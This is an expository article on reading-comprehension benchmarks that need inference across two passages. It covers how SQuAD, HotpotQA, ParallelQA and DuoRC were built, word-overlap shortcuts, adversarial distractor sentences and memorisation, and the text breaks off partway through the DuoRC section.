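# Reading-comprehension benchmarks that require inference across two passages

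## What a reading-comprehension benchmark consists of

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a collection of texts, questions about them, and correct answers. A model receives a text and a question, and earns credit if its answer agrees with the stored one. Schools have long tested pupils this way because nobody can observe understanding directly. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, adopted the method for the same reason.

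*A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as a = f(p, q), where the function f takes a passage p and a question q and gives an answer a. The survey also requires most native speakers to agree that the question concerns the passage and that the answer is correct and contains nothing irrelevant. The passage separates reading comprehension from open-domain question answering, where a system may look for the answer anywhere. A model that ignores the passage and answers from memory is doing open-domain question answering, but this can't be detected from its score.

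Zeng and colleagues trace machine reading comprehension to QUALM, a question-answering program that Lehnert built in 1977. In 1999 Hirschman's group assembled 120 stories at third- to sixth-grade level, and their baseline program scored between 30% and 40%. Even MCTest, a 2013 collection of short stories, had fewer than 3,000 questions, which is too few to train a modern neural network.

Benchmarks also differ in the form of the answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish four tasks in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*: filling a blank in the passage, choosing from a list of options, copying a span, and answering freely. They rate blank-filling as easy to build and mark but a poor test of understanding, and free answering as closest to real use but hard to mark. Copying a span falls in between, which helps explain why so much research uses it.

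An answer span is a continuous stretch of words copied exactly from the given text, from a single word up to the whole passage. The model isn't given a list of options, so it has to choose among all possible spans. A 120-word paragraph has 7,260 of them.

### How crowd workers wrote SQuAD

The standard example is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 English articles with the highest PageRank (a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page), sampled 536 at random, split them into paragraphs and discarded any paragraph under 500 characters. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, wrote 107,785 questions with answers.

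Workers earned $9 an hour and saw one paragraph at a time. They had about four minutes to type up to five questions about it and highlight the answer to each in the text. For a paragraph saying that precipitation "falls under gravity", one worker asked "What causes precipitation to fall?" and highlighted "gravity". For the development and test sets, at least two more workers saw each question with its paragraph and marked the shortest span that answered the question. People often choose slightly different spans ("monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough"), so the extra answers make the scoring fairer. The usual scores are exact match, which requires a word-for-word match with one of the stored answers, and F1, which gives credit for shared words.

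Workers with a paragraph on the screen and less than a minute per question will be tempted to copy a sentence and replace one phrase with "what" or "who". To prevent this, Rajpurkar and colleagues encouraged workers in the instructions to use their own words, put a reminder above every paragraph, and disabled copy and paste.

This partly worked. The team labeled 192 development questions by hand, and every one differed in wording or grammar from the sentence that held its answer. But only 13.6% needed more than one sentence, and that figure includes cases where the reader just had to work out what a pronoun referred to. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), who built *HotpotQA* in response to this weakness, judged that most SQuAD questions could be answered by matching the question with a single sentence. This strategy, called lexical matching, finds an answer by locating the sentence that shares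 the most words with the question.

### Models that point and models that write

SQuAD was large enough to train on, and between 2016 and 2020 the typical system was a neural network that learned from its questions to predict spans. *BERT* (2018) shows how such a system works. The network reads the question and the passage together and turns each word i of the passage into a vector Tᵢ, a list of numbers that encodes the word in its context. Fine-tuning on SQuAD introduces two further vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. The probability that word i starts the answer is

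P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ),

and the formula for the end is the same with E in place of S. The prediction is the span from i to j, with j no earlier than i, for which S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ is largest.

This mechanism alone was enough to exceed human scores on SQuAD 1.1. An ensemble of BERT models, with some extra training on trivia questions, reached 87.4% exact match and 93.2% F1 on the test set, against 82.3% and 91.2% for humans. Zeng and colleagues noted in 2020 that models had passed human scores on many such benchmarks but were still far from human comprehension.

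A span predictor answers by selecting a stretch of text from the passage, so it cannot answer without a passage or give an answer the passage doesn't contain. Facts learned in pre-training may still have influenced BERT's answers on SQuAD. Its pre-training text included 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's paragraphs, and facts learned there could in principle affect which of two candidate spans it chose.

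Today's general language models aren't limited to the words of the passage when they answer, so a model may write "38 years" where the stored answer is "38". In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that exact match agreed poorly with human markers on answers of this kind (a correlation of 0.22), while a second language model acting as judge agreed far better (up to 0.85).

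Loose phrasing makes marking harder, but memory is a worse problem because a model that remembers the answer doesn't need to read the passage. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), ordinary small language models correctly answered between 11% and 40% of SQuAD questions without the passage, while comparison models trained on anonymized text answered less than 2%. That gap suggests the ordinary models were recalling facts, since clues in the wording of the questions would have helped both groups. The problem grows with model size. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of a family of small models, supplying a passage that contained the answer multiplied accuracy on SQuAD questions by 4.4 for the smallest model and by 2.6 for the largest, which already got more right without the passage.

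Telling a model to use only the text may not stop it from answering from memory. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) tested gpt-5-mini on 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on two Wikipedia articles. Without any text, the model got 67% right when told to answer from its own knowledge and none right when told to rely only on the text. With retrieved text and the instruction to rely only on it, the model got 86% right. But for 34 of those correct answers, the retrieval step had missed some of the necessary evidence, and in 8 of the 34 the answer appeared nowhere in the retrieved text. The instruction suppressed recall completely when there was no text, but only partly when there was some. A hundred questions is a small sample, but the result casts doubt on using such an instruction to measure reading.

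### Questions that take more than one step

In benchmarks like HotpotQA, a hop is one reasoning step that draws on one piece of evidence. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of questions with two to four hops, gives the example "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Answering it takes one hop to identify the first President as Sam Nujoma and another to find that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) instead counts hops by the number of separate documents the model draws on, so two steps inside one document would count as one hop.

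A bridge entity is the person, place or thing that links two passages and that a reader must identify before the second passage is useful. Yang and colleagues coined the term for questions like "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", where the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. The question doesn't name Yorke, so a reader has to find his name in one article and then look up his date of birth in another.

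Those two articles are the supporting passages, which the question's writer marked as needed for the answer. A distractor is an added passage that does not support the answer, such as an article about another band's singer for the Radiohead question. In one of its two settings, HotpotQA mixes the two supporting passages with eight distractors and gives the model all ten in shuffled order. A search program picks the distractors from Wikipedia because they share words and word pairs with the question.

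A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning the question was meant to test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts more generally as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, give an example from HotpotQA. The question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. Answering it is supposed to require identifying the father, Peter Schmeichel, who is the bridge entity. But only one of the ten passages mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a search for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" finds the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", without identifying him.

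Jiang and Bansal sampled 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA and found a shortcut of this kind in 26. They explain that the crowd workers saw only the two supporting passages when writing each question, and so could not check whether a distractor offered a competing answer.

### What a score is evidence for

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question. It reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and reports that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows two kinds of test failure from psychological testing. A test can leave out part of the ability, or something irrelevant to the ability can influence the score. Shortcuts and remembered facts are failures of the second kind. If a model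 can earn the point without connecting two passages, the point is not evidence that it can connect them, however hard the question looks to a person.

Trivedi and colleagues suppose that a model gets each step of a question right with probability p, independently of the others, so it answers a question of k hops by the intended route with probability at most pᵏ. They also suppose that it can get the last step right without the results of the earlier ones with probability r. If p = 0.8 and r = 0.7, the intended route succeeds at most 64% of the time on two hops and 41% on four, while skipping to the last step succeeds 70% of the time on both. Adding hops therefore makes the question look harder but increases the shortcut's relative advantage. A benchmark rewards full reasoning only if r is smaller than pᵏ, so Trivedi and colleagues require that no step be answerable without the results of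 the steps before it.

Their analysis covers what a model can find on the page, but models can also answer from memory, and stronger models remember more. In *Hi-Q*, Kim, Park and Han (2026) gave models MuSiQue questions with no text. GPT-4o-mini matched the stored answer exactly on 13.1% of them, and GPT-5 on 25.0%. When GPT-5 had a search system, it frequently supplied bridge entities that the search had never returned. Memory helps more on HotpotQA, where GPT-4o-mini scored 29.4% without text. *GRASP* (2026) describes HotpotQA as increasingly seen as nearly solved, partly because models have memorized its Wikipedia facts. When a benchmark needs world knowledge but isn't meant to measure it, Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores.

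Writing these questions is harder than the job SQuAD's crowd workers had, because each question must require both texts in a passage pair (two texts that go with the same question), not just mention both. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two rock bands, Iron Maiden from the UK and AC/DC from Australia. "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" names both bands but can be answered from the Iron Maiden article alone, whereas "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both articles. However, the answer to the second question is yes or no, which is not a span of text from the passages and can be guessed correctly half the time.

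*HopWeaver* (2025) states a formal rule for bridge questions. Each question corresponds to a path of facts from one entity to the next, and no single document may connect two entities that are not neighbors on the path. An article stating that Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted World's Best Goalkeeper would break the rule. The rule is sensible but not sufficient, because Jiang and Bansal looked for such articles in HotpotQA and found none, yet a reader could still skip the path when the last part of the question was specific enough to identify the answer. The writer therefore needs a question that neither passage answers alone and whose wording does not lead straight to the sentence containing the answer.

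## Word matching between question and passage

To write a question that does not lead straight to the answer, a writer needs to measure how closely its wording matches each sentence of the passage. The usual method is to count shared words, which a few lines of code can do without using the meaning of any sentence. If that code finds the sentence containing the answer most of the time, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence of comprehension.

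### Three ways to count shared words

The simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, treats the question Q and a sentence S as two sets of words. It divides the number of words that are in both sets by the number of different words in the two sets together:

J(Q, S) = |Q ∩ S| / |Q ∪ S|

Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

An invented passage has three sentences: "The town council closed the old ferry in March. Maria Lund, who had piloted it for thirty years, then moved to a lighthouse. The first cars crossed the new bridge in June." Researchers often drop function words such as "the" and "where" before counting, and treat "closed" and "close" as the same word. That leaves six words in the first sentence (town, council, close, old, ferry, March), seven in the second and six in the third.

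The question "In which month did the council shut the old ferry?" paraphrases the first sentence. Three of the question's five content words (month, council, shut, old, ferry) also appear in that sentence, which has six. Together they contain 5 + 6 − 3 = 8 different content words, so the score is 3/8, or 0.375. The other two sentences share no content words with the question and score 0. The best-scoring sentence contains the answer, March.

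The content words in "Where did the ferry's captain live after the council's decision?" are ferry, captain, live, council and decision. Two of them are in the first sentence, which scores 2/9, or 0.22, and the other sentences again score 0. Lexical matching leads to the first sentence, but the answer, a lighthouse, is in the second. To find the answer, a reader has to work out that "it" is the ferry, that the woman who piloted the ferry was its captain, and that the council's decision was to close it.

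Jaccard similarity counts every word equally. If all three sentences mentioned the ferry, the word "ferry" would be no help in choosing between them, yet a match on it would still raise the score. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) corrects for this by giving rare words more weight:

TF-IDF(Q, S) = Σ tf(w, S) · log(N / n(w)), summed over the words w of the question.

Here tf(w, S) is the number of times w occurs in sentence S, N is the number of sentences in the passage, and n(w) is the number of sentences that contain w. A word in all three sentences would have weight log(3/3) = 0. Only one sentence in the passage above contains "ferry", so its weight is log 3, or about 1.1.

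BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents, adds two refinements. Each further occurrence of a word counts for less than the one before, and long sentences lose the advantage they get from simply containing more words:

BM25(Q, S) = Σ IDF(w) · tf(w, S) · (k₁ + 1) / (tf(w, S) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |S| / L))

IDF(w) is a rarity weight like the logarithm in TF-IDF, |S| is the length of the sentence, and L is the average sentence length. The user chooses the constants k₁ and b, often 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, in a sentence of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its rarity weight by 1 and two occurrences multiply it by about 1.38. The multiplier stays below 2.2 however many times the word occurs.

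### The sentence-retrieval test

Wadhwa, Embar and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Inference-Oriented Reading Comprehension*, used all three measures to see how far lexical matching would get on two benchmarks. For each question they picked the most similar sentence in the passage and checked whether it contained the answer. One benchmark was SQuAD. The other was NewsQA, a collection of about 100,000 answerable questions on CNN news stories. The most similar sentence contained the answer this often:

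| Measure | SQuAD | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 79.28% | 38.11% |
| TF-IDF | 81.32% | 51.86% |
| BM25 | 74.26% | 43.45% |

On SQuAD, simple word matching found the right sentence about four times in five. The crowd workers reworded their questions but mostly kept the names and other distinctive words, which are enough to find a sentence.

NewsQA's figures are probably lower partly because of how its questions were written. The question writers saw only a summary of each article, and different workers marked the answers in the full text, so nobody could write a question by editing the sentence that answers it. The same measures scored even lower, at 27% to 31%, on a small set of two-passage questions that 15 annotators wrote for Wadhwa and colleagues.

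NewsQA's articles are also much longer than SQuAD's paragraphs, and length alone lowers the score. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara et al., 2018) reports an average of 30.3 sentences per passage in NewsQA and 5.2 in SQuAD. If one sentence in each passage contains the answer, a random pick finds it about 3% of the time in NewsQA and 19% of the time in SQuAD. One can correct for this by calculating how much of the distance between chance and 100% a measure covers. TF-IDF covers 77% of it on SQuAD and 50% on NewsQA, so most of the gap between the two benchmarks remains. The correction is incomplete, though, because a long article also has more sentences that repeat the question's names without answering it. Comparisons of overlap scores across benchmarks should therefore also report the number of sentences per passage.

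The scores also depend on how word matches are counted. Wadhwa and colleagues do not give their word-splitting rules or BM25 constants. Sugawara and colleagues, who reduced words to their stems, dropped function words and simply counted matches, got 76.3% on SQuAD and 46.3% on NewsQA. The SQuAD score hardly changes with the method, but the NewsQA score ranges from 38% to 52%.

A model that finds the right sentence by matching words still needs another clue to tell which part of the sentence to copy as the answer. One of Rajpurkar and colleagues' baselines kept the candidate answers whose sentences shared the most words and word pairs with the question, then chose among them with another word-matching rule. It scored only 20% F1 on SQuAD.

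### How the models of 2017 used shared words

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, proposed a heuristic that uses answer type as well as word matching. It picks a phrase of the type the question asks for, such as a date for "when", near words from the question. In one of their examples, the question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first says that building went on in many palaces and churches, then lists three buildings with dates in brackets. The heuristic can find the answer by taking the date next to the church's name, without connecting the two sentences as a careful reader would.

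They then measured how much a network gained from knowing which passage words also occurred in the question. Their plain network read the passage without the question, using the question only at the last step to choose the start and end of the answer. It scored 58.2% F1 on SQuAD's development questions. Adding a number to each passage word, 1 if the word also occurred in the question and 0 if not, raised F1 to 71.8%. A second version of the number, which gave partial credit to related words and more weight to rare ones, raised it to 73.8% alone, and the two together raised it to 74.9%. With a few more additions, the system, called FastQA, reached 77.1% on the test set. The best rival single model on the leaderboard scored 77.9%, and most of the rivals had elaborate components for comparing question and passage word by word.

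Weissenborn and colleagues also examined a sample of FastQA's answers. The heuristic would have produced 44 of the 50 correct answers and 35 of the 55 wrong ones. The wrong answers are better evidence that FastQA relies on the heuristic, since a reader who understood the passage would also agree with the heuristic whenever it is right. When asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA answered "Tibetan" instead of "Taoism". "Tibetan" appears between two occurrences of "Buddhism" in the passage.

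If models look for the question's words, a sentence that contains those words but says something else should mislead them. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built such sentences for 1,000 SQuAD questions. A program changed key words in the question to opposites or similar names, made up a false answer of the same type as the true one, and combined them into a statement. For example, it turned "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. Jia and Liang added the sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the question unchanged.

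The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4% when Jia and Liang tried up to five added sentences for each question and kept the one that hurt the model most. Human F1 also fell under that rule, from 92.6% to 79.5%. With a single added sentence chosen at random, human F1 fell only to 89.2%, while the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely averaged about 43%. Of those four models' wrong answers, 96.6% came from the added sentence.

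Two side experiments bear on whether shared words caused the models' errors. One of the four models, an ensemble called BiDAF, resisted the trick more often when the question repeated a run of four words from the original paragraph. Such a run appeared in 41.5% of the questions it still got right and 21.0% of those it lost. In the other experiment, a program searched for ten-word strings of gibberish that would lower the models' scores the most. The four models' average F1 fell to 6.7% when the program could use words from the question, and to 46.1% when it could use only common English words. So the question's words accounted for much of the drop, but gibberish without them still lowered F1 by almost 30 points.

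Retraining did not solve the problem. A model trained on such sentences scored 70.4% on the original attack, apparently because it had learned to ignore the last sentence of the paragraph. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start and changed the set of false answers, the model scored 39.2%, barely better than the model without the extra training.

Sugawara and colleagues tested how many questions in twelve benchmarks a model could answer with such simple clues. On SQuAD, their version of BiDAF scored 80.6% F1 when the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question and 66.4% when it was elsewhere. A score of 66.4% is still high, so matching words with a single sentence cannot explain everything the model got right. They then called a question hard if the answer lay outside the most similar sentence and the model scored nothing when it saw only the question's first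 two words. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions were hard, and BiDAF scored 45.2% on them, against 77.2% on all questions. On NewsQA, 30.0% were hard, and the score fell from 56.4% to 40.9%. Part of each fall comes from the definition of hard, which selects questions that the same model had already failed when it saw only their first two words.

Sugawara and colleagues labeled 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each benchmark by hand, 720 in all, to see what the hard questions needed. Among the valid SQuAD questions, word matching was enough for 13 of 22 easy ones and 5 of 23 hard ones. The pattern was reversed on NewsQA, where word matching was enough for 6 of 14 easy questions and 12 of 18 hard ones. They attributed this to inconsistent labeling and to the many ambiguous questions they had to discard. Because the samples are so small, the labels support the general pattern across the twelve benchmarks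 better than a claim about any one of them.

### Shared words and current language models

All of those models learned mainly from the benchmark's own questions. General language models learn from far more text and may no longer need the words to match. In the clearest tests of this, a model must answer a question about one relevant sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long stretch of irrelevant text. In the early versions, the question repeated words from the needle, so a model could find it by looking for those words.

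*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on needles and questions with almost no words in common. In one example, the needle places a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden, where the opera house stands. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Scores recovered when the team put shared words back, so length alone does not explain the fall. The models had relied on shared words to find the needle in a long text.

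Models have improved since. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, reran a small part of NoLiMa on newer models with texts of up to a million characters, and gave credit only if the model also cited the right line. In one needle, a character has been vegan for years, and the easier question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals. Gemini 3 Flash answered all questions of this kind correctly at every length. At a million characters, GPT-5 got 94% and GPT-4.1 got 81%.

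The harder question asks who cannot eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade contains fish. Scores dropped further on these questions. NoLiMa calls them two-hop, although the second step relies on general knowledge, not a second piece of text. The test had only 16 cases at each length, all about food, so each miss lowers the score by about six points. Still, it is fair to conclude that the best models of 2026 no longer need the question and its evidence to share words when one familiar association links them.

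*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that two small open models scored much lower on NoLiMa as the text got longer. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2% and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. Both stayed above 75% at 32,000 tokens on another long-text task in the same comparison, so they could handle text of that length. The paper's proposed method raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens only to 29.1%.

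Model size alone does not determine accuracy either. Banerjee and colleagues tested models on a version of the harder question in which a second inserted sentence supplied the missing fact. GLM-5.2, an open model, answered 79% of these correctly, while GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's large open model, answered 28%.

The weakness that Jia and Liang exploited, being misled by overlapping words, is harder to assess in current models. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares four kinds of irrelevant record, including one with names almost identical to those in the correct record. Accuracy tended to be lower where the names overlapped more, but four conditions are too few for the correlation to mean much. GPT-4.1 always cited the correct record, even when it took the wrong answer from it, whereas the 2017 models went to the wrong sentence.

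### Matching by meaning

A low overlap score rules out a match on identical words but not on related ones. A question that replaces every word with a synonym would score 0 but still be a simple paraphrase. In the ferry passage, "captain" and "piloted" are different words, but readers easily connect them. FastQA's weighted score already gave credit for such pairs in 2017.

Researchers usually measure this kind of similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a network assigns to words or sentences so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity of a question vector q and a sentence vector s is the cosine of the angle between them:

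cos(q, s) = q · s / (|q| |s|)

Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, used cosine similarity to guess which of three questions a person had in mind while reading a paragraph. They averaged the vectors of the paragraph's words, giving more weight to words the person had looked at for longer, and chose the question closest to this average. The method relies on an earlier finding that the parts of a text relevant to a question tend to be closer to it in meaning.

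The dataset also shows a limit of the sentence-retrieval test. Most of its questions require inference, and the supporting text usually doesn't contain the answer word for word. Without an answer string to search for, the test would need a person to mark the supporting text in advance, as the dataset's creators did.

Comparing embeddings instead of counting shared words would catch synonyms, but it would also flag some questions that need a little reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues ranked every line of their long texts by its embedding similarity to the question, then measured how much text they had to take from the top of the list to be sure of including the needle. A fairly small amount was enough for the fish question. The brandade question required about 1,900 characters out of 10,000 and more than 202,000 out of a million, roughly a fifth of the text at either length. An embedding search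 can detect the single association between "vegan" and "fish", but it loses most of its advantage when the link depends on a fact that neither the question nor the needle states.

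## Two passages about the same events

Crowd workers who write questions from a single passage tend to reuse its words, and asking them to rephrase helps only a little. Another approach adds a second text by a different author, so that the question's wording and its answer come from different texts. Two benchmarks from 2018 do this with parallel passages, which are texts from different sources about the same or related subjects. In ParallelQA, Wadhwa and colleagues gave the model both texts. In *DuoRC*, Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues had workers write questions from one text and, in the harder half of the benchmark, gave the model only the other.

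### Pairing a news story with a Wikipedia page

Wadhwa and colleagues picked 20 articles at random from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories. For each article, they listed the people, places and organizations it mentioned most often and fetched their Wikipedia pages. They split these pages into fragments of at most 500 words and searched for the fragment most similar to the article.

The search turns every text into two lists of numbers. One holds a TF-IDF weight for each word, so texts that share rare words get similar lists. The other is a topic vector. A program learns groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "election", "party" and "vote", and estimates how much of a text belongs to each group. A k-nearest-neighbor search then returns the k fragments whose lists are closest to the article's. After some tuning, 15 of the 20 articles had a matching fragment. Each news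 article occurs in only one pair, but two pairs can share a Wikipedia fragment.

Fifteen people then wrote questions about the pairs, following written instructions and examples. They produced 51 valid questions. The answers are spans of about four words on average, and 30 of them are names. The questions had to test referential inference, which means working out which person, thing or event an expression refers to. Wadhwa and colleagues listed seven other kinds of inference, such as reasoning about time or quantities, and left them for later versions.

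When a question draws on two sources, no sentence in either should paraphrase it. In one pair, the news story reports that Todd Martin beat Pete Sampras in the final of the Queen's Club tennis tournament. The Wikipedia fragment covers Sampras's whole career and describes him as the first man to win 14 Grand Slam singles titles. A question can identify Sampras by his 14 titles and ask about the final. No sentence in either passage mentions both the titles and the final, because Sampras had not yet won all 14 when the reporter wrote the story, and the Wikipedia fragment does not mention the final.

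The sentence-retrieval test succeeded on 27.45% of these questions with Jaccard similarity or BM25 and 31.37% with TF-IDF, compared with more than 74% of SQuAD questions with each of the three measures. The length of the passage pairs explains part of the difference. The Sampras pair has 18 sentences and another pair, about Cambodia, has 14, so a random pick would succeed about 6% or 7% of the time. If those pairs are typical, TF-IDF covers a little over a quarter of the distance between chance and 100%, compared with 77% on SQuAD and half on NewsQA.

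### What 51 questions can show

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BiDAF, DrQA and R-Net, three neural networks that did well on SQuAD and had been trained only on it. Each network received the two passages joined into one text, followed by the question. The table gives exact match and F1 scores.

| Model | SQuAD exact match | ParallelQA exact match | SQuAD F1 | ParallelQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 67.70% | 35.29% (18 of 51) | 77.30% | 42.52% |
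| DrQA | 69.64% | 39.22% (20 of 51) | 78.76% | 47.23% |
| R-Net | 71.07% | 41.18% (21 of 51) | 79.51% | 50.38% |

Each of the 51 questions is worth almost two percentage points. R-Net beat BiDAF by three questions, which is too few to rank them. If the 51 were a random sample from a large set of such questions, R-Net's exact match on the whole set could plausibly be from 29% to 55%. Narrowing that range to plus or minus three points would take about a thousand questions. The true uncertainty is larger, because the questions come from only 15 pairs and several ask about the same event.

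Even so, the whole range is far below R-Net's 71% on SQuAD, so sampling error doesn't explain the drop. The retrieval results are less certain. TF-IDF found 16 of the 51 answer sentences (31%), convincingly below its 51.86% on NewsQA. Jaccard similarity found 14 (27%), but the sample is too small to show a real difference from its 38.11% on NewsQA.

The cause of the drop of about 30 points is less clear. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that the networks had overfitted to lexical patterns, and that they should have performed better because the sources and subjects resemble SQuAD's. But the texts were also longer than SQuAD's paragraphs, one text in each pair was journalism, and the answers were slightly longer. Any of these differences could lower a score even if no question required inference across passages.

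Unfamiliar texts alone can lower a model's score substantially. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, trained a BERT model on six benchmarks, including SQuAD and NewsQA. It averaged 76.3% F1 on those six and 61.8% on twelve others it had not seen in training. ParallelQA would have needed a control, such as ordinary one-sentence questions on the same 15 pairs, to separate the effect of inference from the effect of unfamiliar texts. It also has no human score.

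Wadhwa and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes by hand into four kinds. The most common was choosing a sentence that shared many words with the question but did not contain the answer, the same mistake that Jia and Liang had provoked with added sentences. One question asks for the envoy whom the world's "most powerful intergovernmental organisation" sent to Bosnia. The Wikipedia fragment describes the UN that way, and the news story names its envoy, Yasushi Akashi. The models identified the UN but gave it as the answer instead of Akashi.

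The second most common mistake was copying too much or too little of the text. One question asks where in Bosnia the UN had declared an exclusion zone, and the candidate answers were different parts of the phrase "eastern Bosnian enclave of Gorazde". A model that makes this mistake has found the right place in the text, so these cases are evidence of trouble with answer boundaries, not with inference. DrQA and R-Net tended to copy too little, and BiDAF too much.

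The other two kinds of error were rarer. In one, the models missed a simple logical step, such as that Sampras lost to Martin if Martin beat Sampras. In the other, they gave the wrong type of answer. One question that drew such an answer asks where rebels of RENAMO, an armed movement in Mozambique, beat up an official called Raul Dique. The news story puts the beating at Mocubela and identifies the victim as Dique in its next sentence, so a reader can answer the question without Wikipedia. A model's answer to a ParallelQA question, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of whether it connected two passages.

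### Checking questions against their passages

Wadhwa and colleagues concede that some of their questions, though they require inference, may not require both passages. They don't say how many, but their appendix includes the Sampras and Cambodia pairs with three questions each, so readers can check how many of those six can be answered from one passage.

One Sampras question asks to whom "the first man to win 14 Grand Slam singles titles" lost at Queen's Club. The reader is meant to learn from Wikipedia that this man is Sampras and then find out from the news story who beat him. But a reader who has only the news story and has never heard of Sampras can still answer "Todd Martin". The question asks who beat someone at this tournament, and the story describes only one match, which Martin won.

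The news story is also enough to answer the other two Sampras questions. One asks in which tournament's final the greatest player from 1965 to 2005, meaning Sampras, lost to Todd Martin, and the story mentions only one final. The other asks how many career titles Martin had after beating GQ magazine's award winner at Queen's Club, and the story calls the win Martin's third title.

In all three questions, the writer takes a fact from the news story and replaces Sampras's name with a description from Wikipedia. This makes the question longer and harder to follow, but the rest of the question still identifies the match. A description from another passage makes that passage necessary only if the answer depends on who the description fits.

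In the Cambodia pair, the news story reports that the country's co-premiers, Prince Norodom Ranariddh and Hun Sen, had agreed to peace talks with the Khmer Rouge. The Wikipedia fragment, about Hun Sen, gives his birth name as Hun Bunal. One question reads "According to Hun Bunal, what is the basis of talks on May 27th?" The answer is a peace plan that King Sihanouk had proposed. A reader is supposed to learn from Wikipedia that Hun Bunal is Hun Sen, and then find what Hun Sen said about the talks.

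Word matching finds the answer without that step. The question's content words are according, Hun, Bunal, basis, talks, May and 27th. If "27th" matches "27", the answer sentence, which mentions the peace plan, contains four of them (Hun, talks, May and 27). No other sentence in either passage contains more than two. The sentence about Hun Sen's change of name contains Hun and Bunal. Jaccard similarity is about 0.15 for the answer sentence and 0.12 for the name sentence. TF-IDF separates them more clearly, at about 7.4 and 3.8, because the date occurs only once in the two passages. If "27th" doesn't match "27", the answer sentence still leads by 4.7 to 3.8 on TF-IDF but falls narrowly behind on Jaccard similarity.

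The change of name does not prevent shortcuts, because "Hun" appears in both names and the date identifies the right sentence. A reader could also answer from the news story alone, since it mentions only one set of talks on May 27 and one plan.

Another question asks until which year the Cambodian co-premiers held office. The Wikipedia fragment alone is enough to answer it, because it describes Hun Sen as serving alongside Ranariddh until a coup in 1997. The last question asks with whom the President of the Cambodian People's Party was holding the peace talks. The news story names two co-premiers but does not mention the party, so a reader with only the story must guess which of the two is the party's president. The Wikipedia fragment identifies Hun Sen as the president, so the answer is Ranariddh. A reader with only the fragment might also guess Ranariddh, but the fragment does not mention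 the talks.

By this reading, one of the six questions needs both passages. Six questions are too few to estimate the share among all 51, though Wadhwa and colleagues presumably chose examples they considered good. In the question that needs both, the answer passage has two candidates who play the same part in the story, and readers can choose between them only by using the other passage. The other questions lack this ambiguity. The Sampras story, for example, has one winner and one loser, so readers don't need Wikipedia to tell which is the answer.

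Wadhwa and colleagues also note that long passages and strict instructions make such questions slow and difficult to write, so workers may invent one description of a person and reuse it across questions. The researchers planned a larger pilot before collecting questions on a large scale.

### DuoRC and its movie plots

DuoRC is more than a thousand times larger. Saha and colleagues started from 40,000 popular movies on IMDb, a film website, and kept the 7,680 that had plot summaries of more than 100 words both there and on Wikipedia. The IMDb plots average 926 words and the Wikipedia plots 580. The two versions of a story share little vocabulary, with an average Jaccard similarity of 26% over whole plots.

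The first group of workers read only the Wikipedia plot and wrote 85,773 questions with short answers. They copied 70% of the answers from the text and wrote the rest in their own words. Two to three weeks later, a second group answered the same questions from the IMDb plot. The first group had 2,559 workers and the second had 8,021, with only 703 people in both. The team cut long plots into segments and posted each question separately with each segment so that workers didn't have to read the whole text.

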